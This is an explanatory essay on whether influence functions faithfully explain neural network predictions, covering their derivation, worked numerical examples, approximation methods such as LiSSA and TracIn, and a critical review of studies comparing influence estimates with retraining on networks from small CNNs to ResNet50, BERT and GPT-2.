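# Are influence functions reliable explanations of neural network predictions?

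## What is an influence function?

An influence function is a formula from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if one data point counted for slightly more or less. In machine learning, the model is often a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a collection of training examples. Given one training example and one query (an input and the output to be explained), the influence function estimates how giving the example more weight would raise or lower the loss on the query. Researchers rank training examples by this estimate and treat the highest-ranked ones as the data the prediction depends on. Influence functions are one method of training data attribution, which credits a model's behaviour to particular training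 examples.

Koh and Liang (2017) applied the formula to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They observed that earlier attempts to explain a network's output mostly treated the trained network as fixed and looked at how it led to a particular prediction, for instance by altering the input. They wanted to trace the trained network itself back through the learning algorithm to its training data.

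### Leave-one-out retraining

The simplest way to find out whether a training example mattered to a prediction is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, retraining on the rest of the data, and checking how the loss on the query changes. If the loss goes up, the example was helping with that query, and if it goes down, the example was hurting.

Retraining takes a lot of computation because each training example needs its own training run. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, has 50,000 training images, so a full set of scores would take 50,000 runs. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), which tested influence methods on language models, calls this infeasible for large ones. An influence function estimates the result of retraining from a single trained model.

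### The derivation

Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z at parameters θ, and R(θ) for the average loss over all n training examples. Ideally, training ends at the parameters θ̂ that make R as small as possible. Now put a little extra weight ε on one example z, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the average training loss plus ε times the loss on a training example z. At ε = 0, these are the trained model's parameters, θ̂. At ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which is equivalent to removing z from the training set. As ε goes from 0 to −1/n, θ(ε) therefore moves from the trained model's parameters to those of the leave-one-out model. The influence function is the derivative of θ(ε) at ε = 0.

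To find the slope, use the fact that at a minimum the gradient (the list of first derivatives with respect to the parameters, written ∇) is zero. For every ε, then,

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this with respect to ε and set ε to 0. By the chain rule the first term becomes H · dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. By the product rule the second term becomes ∇L(z, θ̂) plus a piece with ε in front of it, and that piece vanishes. This leaves H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, or

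dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

That is the influence of z on the parameters. One more use of the chain rule carries it to the loss on a query q:

dL(q, θ(ε))/dε = −∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Multiplying either expression by −1/n gives the estimated effect of removing z.

The formula compares the query's gradient with the training example's, after rescaling by the inverse Hessian. An example that the model fits badly has a large gradient and so tends to have a large influence. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the other training points' "resistance" to a change in the parameters. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, moving the parameters barely raises the loss on the rest of the data, so a single example can shift them a long way. They tested the effect of this term on a simple classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, the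 formula rated every training image with the query's label as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful, whereas the full formula rated many images with the query's label as harmful.

In the formula above, a positive value means that extra weight on z raises the query's loss, so z is harmful. Helpful examples have negative values. Many later papers drop the minus sign, which reverses the interpretation. Sindlinger and colleagues drop it because they score the effect of removing an example, so a high positive score in their work marks an example that supported the prediction.

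### What the derivation assumes

Koh and Liang assumed that the average training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. If there were several minima, θ(ε) would not be one well-defined path, and retraining might reach a different minimum. *Concept Influence* (2026) traces the requirement of a unique global minimum to the formula's origins in classical statistics. The Hessian must also have an inverse, which it lacks if the loss is perfectly flat in some direction. And training must have converged, because the derivation starts from a gradient of zero.

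Neural networks usually violate all of these conditions. Their losses are often flat or curve downwards in some directions, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, and people rarely train them until the gradient vanishes. Koh and Liang showed that if training stops early, near a minimum, a single corrective step from there splits approximately into two parts. One part follows the leftover gradient and is the same whichever example gets extra weight. The other is the change that the influence function gives. The influence function can therefore still show how the effects of examples differ when training is unfinished, at least close to a minimum.

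### A worked example

We can fit a model with a single parameter θ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, using the loss L(z, θ) = ½(θ − z)². The average loss is smallest at the mean, so θ̂ = 4. How would θ̂ change if we removed the 10?

The gradient of the loss on the 10 is θ̂ − 10 = −6. The second derivative is 1 for every point, so H = 1, and the influence of the 10 on the parameter is −1 × (−6) = 6. Removing the 10 corresponds to ε = −1/4, so the predicted change is −1.5 and the predicted estimate is 2.5. The actual estimate without the 10 is the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2, a change of −2.

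If the query is the value 2, its loss is ½ × 2² = 2 before the removal and 0 after it, a real change of −2. The gradient of this loss at θ̂ is 4 − 2 = 2, so the influence function for the loss is 2 × 6 = 12, and the predicted change is −12/4 = −3. The predicted loss after removal is therefore −1, which is impossible because a squared error cannot be negative.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes removal as a finite step that the influence function replaces with two first-order approximations. In this example, the first puts the new estimate at 2.5 instead of 2. The second treats the query's loss as a straight line with the slope it has at 4, although the real curve flattens out on the way to 2. The second approximation causes most of the error. The true loss at 2.5 is 0.125, so the first approximation alone would have given a change of −1.875.

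Four points is a tiny dataset, and the 10 makes up a quarter of it. For the mean in general, removing z moves the estimate by (θ̂ − z)/(n − 1), and the influence function predicts (θ̂ − z)/n. Keep the mean at 4 and the removed point at 10, and let the dataset grow:

| Examples | Real change in the estimate | Predicted change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | −0.1538 | −0.15 | 0.0038 |
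| 400 | −0.015038 | −0.015 | 0.000038 |

The effect shrinks roughly as 1/n and the error roughly as 1/n², so the relative error also shrinks. With 40 examples, the loss on the query at 2 changes by −0.296, compared with a predicted change of −0.300.

The prediction falls short because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, including the removed point. The Newton step, a closely related method, uses the curvature of only the remaining points. Here it divides −6 by 3, where the influence function divides by 4, and gives exactly −2. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, point out that the Newton step is exact for any quadratic loss but needs a new inverse for every removal, while an influence function reuses a single one. They also analyzed logistic regression, a standard convex classifier, with randomly drawn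 Gaussian features. When one random example is removed, their bounds imply that the influence function's error in the parameters is about d^(3/2)/n², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters. The error still shrinks as 1/n², as in the mean example, but it grows with the number of parameters. Their theorem assumes that d is far smaller than the square root of n, which is far from true for most neural networks.

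The influence function for a group of examples is the sum of the values for its members. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* points out that this additivity comes from the approximation and does not hold for retraining. Removing both the 3 and the 10 from the four numbers lowers the mean by 2.5, but the summed influences predict a change of 0.25 − 1.5 = −1.25, half of the real change. The exact leave-one-out changes, +0.33 and −2, do not add up to −2.5 either.

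### From regression diagnostics to neural networks

Statisticians developed these tools for problems closer in size to the four numbers than to a modern network. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to see how badly small departures from a model's assumptions can disturb it. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit. Cook and Weisberg gave the practical motive in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*. A few unusual cases can dominate a regression, so an analyst needs to find them and decide what to do with them. The formula that Koh and Liang used comes from *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg,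 1982). Hampel's curve depends on the true distribution behind the data, and Cook (1986) suspected that it might be "more of a hindrance than a help" for diagnostics.

Koh and Liang proposed and demonstrated four uses for influence functions. The first was to understand a model's behaviour. They compared two classifiers that both correctly labelled a picture of a fish. One was a support vector machine, which relied on training images that looked similar pixel by pixel. The other was Inception, an image network, and some of its most helpful training images for the fish were pictures of dogs. The second use was to attack a model. They used influence functions to choose changes to a single training image that were too small to see, and these changes flipped the network's answer on 335 of 591 test images that it had classified correctly.

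The third use was diagnosing bad training data. Koh and Liang took hospital records and removed most of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving four children, three of whom had been. The resulting model wrongly classified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients, whereas the cause was not obvious from the model's coefficients. The fourth use, finding mislabelled examples, has remained in use longer than most of the others.

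These are good demonstrations, but they provide little evidence about whole networks. The hospital and mislabelling studies used logistic regression. In the image experiments, Koh and Liang froze every layer of Inception except the top one, which they acknowledged is equivalent to fitting a logistic regression on the features from the lower layers. All four applications therefore concern convex models, where the assumptions more or less hold. However, Koh and Liang also compared influence estimates with the results of retraining on a small network that they trained in full.

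### Running the formula on a network

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, and the number of operations needed to invert it grows as p³. Even a network with a million parameters, very small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so nobody computes the inverse directly at this scale.

Computing H⁻¹ itself is unnecessary because the formula only uses its product with the query's gradient, called an inverse-Hessian-vector product. Once this product is available for a query, each training example requires only one gradient and one dot product. For a single example, multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient, and the matrix never has to be stored in memory. The remaining problem is how to use products with H to compute a product with H⁻¹.

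Koh and Liang used two methods for this. Conjugate gradients treats the task as a minimisation: H⁻¹v is the vector t at which ½tᵀHt − vᵀt is smallest, and the algorithm approaches it through repeated multiplications by H. Each multiplication passes over the whole training set. LiSSA, the faster alternative, starts from r = v and repeats the update

r ← v + (I − H) r,

with a cheap estimate of H from one example or a small batch at each step. If r stops changing, then Hr = v, which is the answer. In one dimension, with H = 0.5 and v = 1, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, which is 1/0.5. With H = 0.01 it creeps towards 100 and closes only one per cent of the remaining gap at each step. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, note that on deep networks LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations.

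With H = −0.1, the sequence grows without limit. Real networks also have directions of negative curvature, and the usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal. This raises the curvature in every direction by λ. If λ is large enough, the curvature is positive in every direction and the inverse exists. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for their small network. Zhu and Cangelosi recommend also replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix whose curvature is never negative, even before damping.

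The drawback of damping is that the scores depend on λ, which the analyst picks. A direction with curvature 0.001 enters the undamped inverse with a factor of 1,000, but at λ = 0.01 the factor drops to about 91. The factors for sharply curved directions barely change, so the choice of λ determines how much the flattest directions count.

Many studies simplify the calculation by computing influence through the last layer only. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, did this for an image network on CIFAR-10 because the Hessian of the whole model required too much computation, while the last-layer Hessian was small enough to invert directly. This leaves out an example's effect on the lower layers, which form the features that the last layer uses.

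### TracIn

Garima and colleagues designed TracIn to work without a Hessian or any assumption of convergence. Each small training step changes the loss on the query a little. In its ideal version, TracIn credits a training example with the total drop in the query's loss over all the steps that used that example. If every step uses one example, the credits of all examples add up exactly to the drop in the query's loss between the start and the end of training.

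Computing this exactly would mean choosing the query before training and measuring its loss at every step. Two shortcuts make the method practical. For a small step on example z, the drop in the query's loss is approximately the step size η times the dot product of the two gradients. In a test on handwritten digits, the correlation between this approximation and the real change in loss at each step was 0.978. Then, in place of every step, the method uses a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

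TracIn(z, q) = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(q, θᵢ), summed over the saved checkpoints θᵢ.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the sum may be less accurate because it skips everything between checkpoints. A training example with a positive TracIn score lowered the query's loss and is called a "proponent", while one with a negative score raised it and is called an "opponent". In the mean example, the dot product at θ̂ is 2 × (−6) = −12, so the 10 is an opponent of the query at 2. The influence function gave +12 for the same effect.

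Garima and colleagues use the case of duplicates to argue against leave-one-out. If a training set contains two copies of an image, deleting one may change nothing, even though the copies together can matter a great deal. TracIn assigns influence to both. But it describes the path that one training run took and doesn't show what would have happened without the example, since other data might have taught the network the same thing. Dropping the Hessian also limits which harmful examples TracIn can detect. In the classifier of 1s and 7s, the dot product of two gradients is never negative for images with the same label, at any checkpoint, so TracIn could not have flagged the harmful 7s that Koh and Liang found.

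To judge either method against retraining, researchers usually report the correlation between estimated and real changes over many training examples. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the pairs of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order of the values matters. Both correlations stay the same if every estimated change is wrong by the same positive factor. In the mean example, every predicted change in the estimate is three quarters of the real one, yet both correlations equal 1.

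## Do influence estimates match retraining in every architecture?

### Checks that came out well

Koh and Liang started with a model that meets the formula's assumptions. They trained logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and chose a test image that the model misclassified. They took the 500 training images with the largest influence scores, positive or negative, and retrained the model with each one removed in turn. The predicted changes in the loss on the test image closely matched the actual changes. LiSSA's estimates matched retraining about as well as those from conjugate gradients, and even a single noisy LiSSA run was enough to identify the most influential images.

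The small network that Koh and Liang trained in full was convolutional, meaning that it scans an image with small filters. It had seven sets of convolutional layers and 2,616 parameters, and they trained it on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps. Training had still not converged and the Hessian had no usable inverse, so they added damping. For the 100 most influential training images, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

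To measure the actual changes, they removed an image and trained for another 30,000 steps from the existing parameters. This is called warm-start retraining, and it keeps the new model close to the old one, where the influence formula is most likely to be accurate. Cold-start retraining repeats the whole run from the original initialisation, which takes far more computation and can produce quite different parameters.

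Choosing the images with the largest scores also raises the correlation. If half of these images help the query and half hurt it, an estimate that gets every sign right but orders the images at random within each half would still have a Spearman correlation of about 0.75. A high correlation over the largest scores is therefore weaker evidence about their order than it seems.

Many networks contain units whose output has a kink, where no second derivative exists. Koh and Liang examined this problem on a support vector machine, whose loss has a similar kink. The raw formula considerably overestimated the effects of removing training examples. When they computed the estimates from a slightly smoothed version of the loss, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.95.

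### A removal test on BERT

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tried the method on BERT, a language network. BERT is a transformer, the design that today's language models also use. They froze the first 8 of its 12 layers and trained the rest on 10,000 examples, once to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative and once to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each query, they removed a tenth of the training data at a time, retrained, and checked how the model's confidence in its original prediction changed. These are the averages over five random seeds:

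| Training examples removed (10%) | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive of the prediction | −6.00% (± 1.12) | −11.62% (± 2.09) |
| Most opposed to the prediction | +0.17% (± 0.50) | +2.01% (± 1.44) |
| Scores nearest zero | −1.30% (± 0.54) | +1.01% (± 0.97) |
| Random | −1.67% (± 0.54) | +0.13% (± 1.07) |

Han and colleagues concluded that influence functions behave "reasonably and reliably" for BERT on these tasks. Removing the 1,000 most supportive examples had a far larger effect than removing 1,000 random ones, so the scores clearly carry some information. But errors in individual scores largely average out over a group that large.

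As a rough calculation, suppose the scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with the true effects, both follow bell curves, and the effects of separate examples simply add up. The 1,000 examples in the top tenth by score would then have true effects averaging 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. Removing them all would shift the prediction by about eleven times the typical variation from removing random groups of the same size. So scores that are nearly useless for ranking individual examples could pass this test easily.

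Labels may also explain part of the drop. In one example from Han and colleagues, the most supportive training examples all had the predicted label, and the most opposing ones had the other label. Removing many examples with one label would probably lower the model's confidence in that label, however they were chosen. A fairer comparison would remove random examples with the predicted label, but none of the four groups does this.

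### Basu, Pope and Feizi's tests on deeper networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) investigated which other networks the method works for. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species. At this size they could compute the Hessian and invert it exactly, which ruled out a poor approximation of the inverse as the cause of any mismatch. Their query was the test flower with the highest loss. They compared the estimates with the results of warm-start retraining for the top sixth of the training flowers, at most 25.

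Influence estimates matched retraining much better with weight decay, a common training option that penalises large parameters. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Like damping, weight decay adds the same curvature in every direction. Damping changes only the estimate, but weight decay also affects the retrained model because it changes the loss that training minimises. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, and even after Basu and colleagues added damping, the predicted parameter changes were much further from the real ones.

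When Basu and colleagues widened the network from 8 units to 50, the correlation with retraining fell from 0.82 to 0.56. It also fell as they added layers, and the error in the predicted parameter changes was particularly large beyond five layers. The maximum curvature of the loss increased with depth, which they suggested as a partial explanation. Replacing the exact inverse with a stochastic approximation lowered the correlations only slightly, though the drop was greater in deeper networks.

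They also tested a small convolutional network like Koh and Liang's. With weight decay, they again found good agreement for the 100 top-ranked training images, though the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the query. Agreement was much worse for 100 images at the 30th percentile of the scores, where the estimated effects were small and close together.

The main experiment compared this small network with LeNet, an early convolutional network that here had 44,000 parameters, and with deeper image networks from the VGG and ResNet families. Basu and colleagues used one query with the highest loss and another with a median loss. For each query, they removed the 40 top-ranked training images one at a time and retrained from the trained parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. Their Spearman correlations were:

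| Data | Network | Highest-loss query | Median-loss query | Highest-loss query, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| MNIST | VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| MNIST | VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| MNIST | ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
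| CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG14 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, influence estimates match retraining well for the small network and poorly for the deep ones. Each correlation is computed from only 40 training images, so a measured value of 0.22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. The correlations are precise enough to distinguish the small network from ResNet50, but far too imprecise to rank the deep networks.

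The CIFAR-10 results are less consistent. VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet18 all had higher correlations without weight decay. With 40 images per test, none of these three gaps is large enough to rule out chance, but they give no sign that weight decay helped. LeNet's correlation was much higher with weight decay (0.69) than without it (0.09). Basu and colleagues used the same weight-decay setting throughout and suspected that different networks need different ones.

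They also found better agreement on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST for the same deep networks. They attributed this to the networks having less spare capacity on CIFAR-10, the harder task. The explanation fits the Iris result for wide networks, but they didn't test it separately on the image networks.

Influence estimates matched retraining poorly on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For ResNet18, trained with weight decay, the Spearman correlation over several queries together was 0.11, compared with 0.78 for the small network on MNIST. Estimates for groups were no better in preliminary tests, where correlations for groups of various sizes ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 for ResNet18 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100.

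### The ImageNet result

The largest test used ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, and a ResNet50 with 25.5 million parameters. Basu and colleagues chose two test images at random, a kit fox and a gila monster (a spotted lizard). For each, they removed the 50 top-ranked training images one at a time and continued training for two more passes through the data. The correlations between the estimated and measured effects were all below 0.15.

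They then trained for two more epochs without removing anything. The loss fell by 0.679 on one query and rose by 0.066 on the other. The fall must have been on the kit fox, whose loss started at 2.634, because the gila monster's started at only 0.081 and could not have fallen that far. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million seems unlikely to usually change a loss as much as this extra training on the same data did.

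Drift of this kind doesn't affect the correlation if it is the same in every run, because adding a constant to all the real changes leaves the correlation unchanged. Drift that varies between runs can lower it, and Basu and colleagues did see high variability among the retrained models. If that variation were five times as large as the true effects, even a perfect estimate would have a correlation of only about 0.2 with the measured changes. So we can't tell from the ImageNet numbers whether the estimates or the measurements are bad. Basu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and proposed removing groups of images from the training data when testing models this large.

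### Is the test to blame?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that influence functions might appear fragile because the tests were flawed. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network, with different random initialisations, and found no significant effect of depth or width on the Spearman correlation. They pointed out that Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical test of their own depth and width results.

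The criticism of single runs is fair, but the new Iris experiment differed from the original. Epifano and colleagues removed the 40 training flowers with the highest loss, whereas Basu and colleagues had used the most influential ones. More importantly, Epifano's group retrained only the last layer and computed influence scores only for its parameters. As with Koh and Liang's frozen Inception network, this leaves a convex problem however many layers lie underneath, so depth could do little to make the estimates less accurate. The result casts doubt on the original Iris trend, but it doesn't show that the formula stays accurate in deep networks when every layer is retrained.

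Epifano and colleagues found that influence estimates matched retraining much less well on larger networks. They tested a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten repeats and weight decay throughout. Only the small network on MNIST gave a significant correlation between the estimates and retraining. Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each parameter instead of a single value, had improved the estimates on Iris but made no difference in these tests.

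Epifano and colleagues described this as agreeing with the earlier findings, but the agreement is only partial. Basu and colleagues, who are critical of influence functions, had measured 0.69 for LeNet and 0.63 for VGG13 on CIFAR-10. Epifano and colleagues defend influence functions but got worse results on both networks, perhaps partly because they used last-layer scores.

Epifano and colleagues raise two objections to the method of testing, and the more convincing one concerns warm starts. When they followed the query's loss during retraining, it settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST. They took the jumps as a sign that the network had left the minimum it started from, so the formula no longer applied. Basu and colleagues had compared warm and cold starts and found similar parameters and correlations. Epifano and colleagues replied that nobody had shown this to hold for large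 datasets, and the ImageNet drift gives their doubt some support.

Their other objection is to Spearman correlation. They showed two plots, each with a correlation of about 0.85. On Iris, the estimates followed the real changes closely apart from scale, but on MNIST their sizes were badly wrong. So the rank correlation can be high even when the fit is bad, which matters to anyone who wants to know how much a training example contributed. But this is a poor defence of influence functions, because ignoring errors in size makes the estimates look better than they are and so can't explain why so many of the correlations on deep networks were low.

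The design of each test matters for what it can show:

| Test | Examples removed | Start of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang, small network | 100 largest scores, singly | Trained parameters |
| Han and colleagues, BERT | Groups of 1,000 | New runs with five seeds |
| Basu and colleagues, Iris | Top sixth by score, singly | Trained parameters |
| Basu and colleagues, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Top 40 by score, singly | Trained parameters |
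| Basu and colleagues, ImageNet | Top 50 by score, singly | Trained parameters |
| Epifano and colleagues, Iris | 40 with the highest loss, singly | Trained parameters, top layer only |
| Epifano and colleagues, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Top 40 by score, singly | Trained parameters |

None of these tests removed single examples at random. A test restricted to the top-ranked examples can show that some of them matter less than their scores suggest, but not that the formula ranked an important example low, which would be just as serious a fault in an explanation. The results for images at the 30th percentile suggest that random examples would usually have given lower correlations.

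If warm-start tests can't be trusted on large networks, they can't show whether the explanations are accurate there. Epifano and colleagues concluded that there is therefore no evidence that the explanations are inaccurate, but this is too generous, because anyone who offers an explanation needs some reason to believe it.

### Newer tests on transformers

Researchers who test influence methods on transformers now often avoid removing single examples. A common measure is the linear datamodeling score, which *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes as the Spearman correlation between predictions made by adding up influence scores and the outputs of models retrained on subsets of the data. The subsets don't depend on the scores, so the test covers low-ranked examples as well as top-ranked ones. Each subset also leaves out many examples, whose combined effect is more likely to stand out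 from the noise than the effect of one.

*Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for data attribution, applied this test to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using 50 queries and 400 retrained models. It tested EK-FAC, which approximates the inverse Hessian well enough to make influence functions practical on language models, and two methods that follow the training process more closely. All three had scores comparable to the published ones. This kind of measurement seems to be repeatable, but the same can't be said of the single-removal results on LeNet and VGG13.

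Good results on subsets don't show that the influence score for any one example is accurate, for the same reason that the BERT result doesn't. The subset test can also underrate a method. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that the test adds up the influence scores of every example in a subset, so one very inaccurate score can spoil the total. A test that removes only the top-ranked examples doesn't require such consistent scores, so a method might find the most important examples quite well and still do poorly on subsets.

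Removing a single training example can have a measurable effect, but it takes many training runs to see it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports a near-zero correlation between predicted and actual outcomes for a small network, and a clear signal only after averaging over many random seeds. Repeating this on a large language model would be extremely expensive.

For models far larger than GPT-2, Li and colleagues replaced retraining with the tail-patch score, which measures whether one additional training step on the top-ranked examples makes the model more likely to produce the query's output. They ran it on OLMo-3-7B (about 7 billion parameters) and Apertus-70B (about 70 billion). The test changes the model itself and takes very little compute. But it measures the effect of showing an example to a finished model again and, like TracIn, doesn't show what would have happened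 without that example.

Sindlinger and colleagues retrained GPT-2-type models without selected kinds of sentences and found that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average. This finding does not show that influence estimates predict the effect of removing a single example.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the transformer design itself makes influence less stable. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each word draw on the others. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) studied a simplified form of attention and measured how often training examples switch between helpful and harmful after a perturbation. In tasks with several classes, the rate of switching was six to nine times higher with attention. The paper recommends combining scores from several checkpoints.

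These influence values came from a formula, without any retraining. An unstable ranking also isn't necessarily wrong, because if a transformer's dependence on its training data shifts easily, accurate scores should shift too. The finding is a reason to recheck rankings as a model changes, but it doesn't show how well they match retraining.

### Unsuitable whatever the architecture?

Basu and colleagues' results include a neural network in which influence estimates and retraining had a correlation of 0.87. Even so, people sometimes generalize from these results to all neural networks. The forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, for instance, cites them as showing that influence functions are a "terrible approximation" of leave-one-out for neural networks.

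*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* comes closer to a general argument. It starts from the finding that existing estimates predict leave-one-out retraining poorly, and analyses five assumptions that are problematic for modern-scale deep networks. If the poor predictions come from assumptions that nearly all large networks break, the problem should be widespread. That is a good reason to doubt the estimates in an untested architecture, but they would still need to be tested there, because the small convolutional network broke several of the assumptions and its estimates still matched retraining well.

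Influence estimates have matched retraining poorly in almost every deep architecture tested. On CIFAR-10, however, the correlation reached 0.73 for VGG13 and 0.69 for ResNet18. I would not give either number much weight as evidence for the method, since each comes from one query and 40 images, and VGG13 showed no significant correlation in the later experiments. Most of the other evidence on deep networks is discouraging, including near-zero correlations that another group found across five architectures in 2022.

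Influence estimates match retraining better in some architectures than in others. On MNIST, the same procedure gave 0.87 for the small network and 0.22 for ResNet50, a gap far too large to be explained by the choice of 40 images.

It is much less clear that architecture causes the gap. The networks in that comparison differ in depth, number of parameters and type of layer at once. Even for a single architecture, ResNet18 trained without weight decay, the correlation on a highest-loss query was 0.11 on MNIST and 0.69 on CIFAR-10. The data, the training settings and the query seem to matter at least as much as the architecture.

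None of these experiments shows single-example influence scores reliably matching retraining across many queries on large networks trained in full, so such scores deserve general distrust on these networks. The evidence does not support dividing architectures into safe and unsafe. Using the scores to explain a prediction requires checking them against retraining on the same network, trained the same way, and on more than one query.

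## Why do influence estimates and retraining disagree?

An influence estimate can differ from the result of retraining because the calculation is inaccurate, or because retraining measures something that the formula doesn't describe. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each cause contributes. They started from cold-start retraining and changed one thing at a time until they arrived at the influence estimate. Three of the changes alter the quantity being calculated and produce what the paper calls "gaps", while the other two are approximations and produce "errors".

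### Three gaps

The warm-start gap is the difference between the results of cold-start and warm-start retraining. If the loss has a single minimum, both runs end there and the gap is zero. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many minima, so the starting point affects which one training reaches.

A model with two parameters shows why the starting point for retraining matters. Suppose a and b both start at 0, and the two training examples have losses ½(a − 1)² and ½(b − 1)². Training on both examples gives a = 1, b = 1. If we remove the second example and retrain from the start, nothing moves b, so the model ends at a = 1, b = 0. If we instead retrain from the trained parameters, the loss on the remaining example is already zero, so the model stays at a = 1, b = 1. The influence function gives the second example an influence of zero, because the model fits it perfectly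 and its gradient is zero. This estimate matches the result of retraining from the trained parameters, but not the result of retraining from the start, which shows that the model learned b entirely from the second example.

The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding λ to every curvature has the same effect on the formula as adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² to the loss, where θ̂ is the trained parameters. A damped estimate therefore corresponds to warm-start retraining with a penalty for moving away from θ̂. In a direction whose curvature equals λ, the penalty halves the predicted movement. For a quadratic loss, stopping training early has a similar effect, so a damped estimate also resembles a short retraining run. Damping can also distort comparisons between algorithms. Bae and colleagues traced a reported accuracy advantage of LiSSA over conjugate gradients to Koh and Liang's software,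 which damped the two by different amounts.

The non-convergence gap arises when training stops before the gradient reaches zero. Suppose training on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 stops at an estimate of 3 instead of reaching the mean, 4. Removing the 10 and continuing to train, as a warm-start test does, moves the estimate to 2, a change of −1. Continuing with all four numbers would have moved it to 4, a change of +1. The removal therefore contributes −2 and the extra training +1, but the test measures only their sum. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of extra training as a nuisance, and say that where this gap causes the disagreement, the influence function is arguably more useful than retraining. This seems right to me for anyone who wants to know what one example did.

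### Two errors

Linearisation error arises because influence functions approximate a curved response with a straight line. This is why the influence function predicted a change of −1.5 instead of the actual −2 when we removed the 10 from the fully trained model. The error grows with the weight of the data removed. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that influence functions tend to underestimate the effects of removals when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more, even if the model is simple.

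Solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product approximately. Stopping LiSSA early, for example, acts like additional damping.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues wanted a target that a damped influence function on an unfinished model could be expected to hit. Ordinary retraining won't do, because the unfinished model isn't at a minimum of the training loss. So they replaced the training loss with a similar one for which the current parameters are already optimal. Write θˢ for those parameters and f(θ, xᵢ) for the network's output on training input xᵢ. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) for a training example z gives the parameters θ that minimise

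(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The sum penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. It measures each change with a Bregman divergence,

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ),

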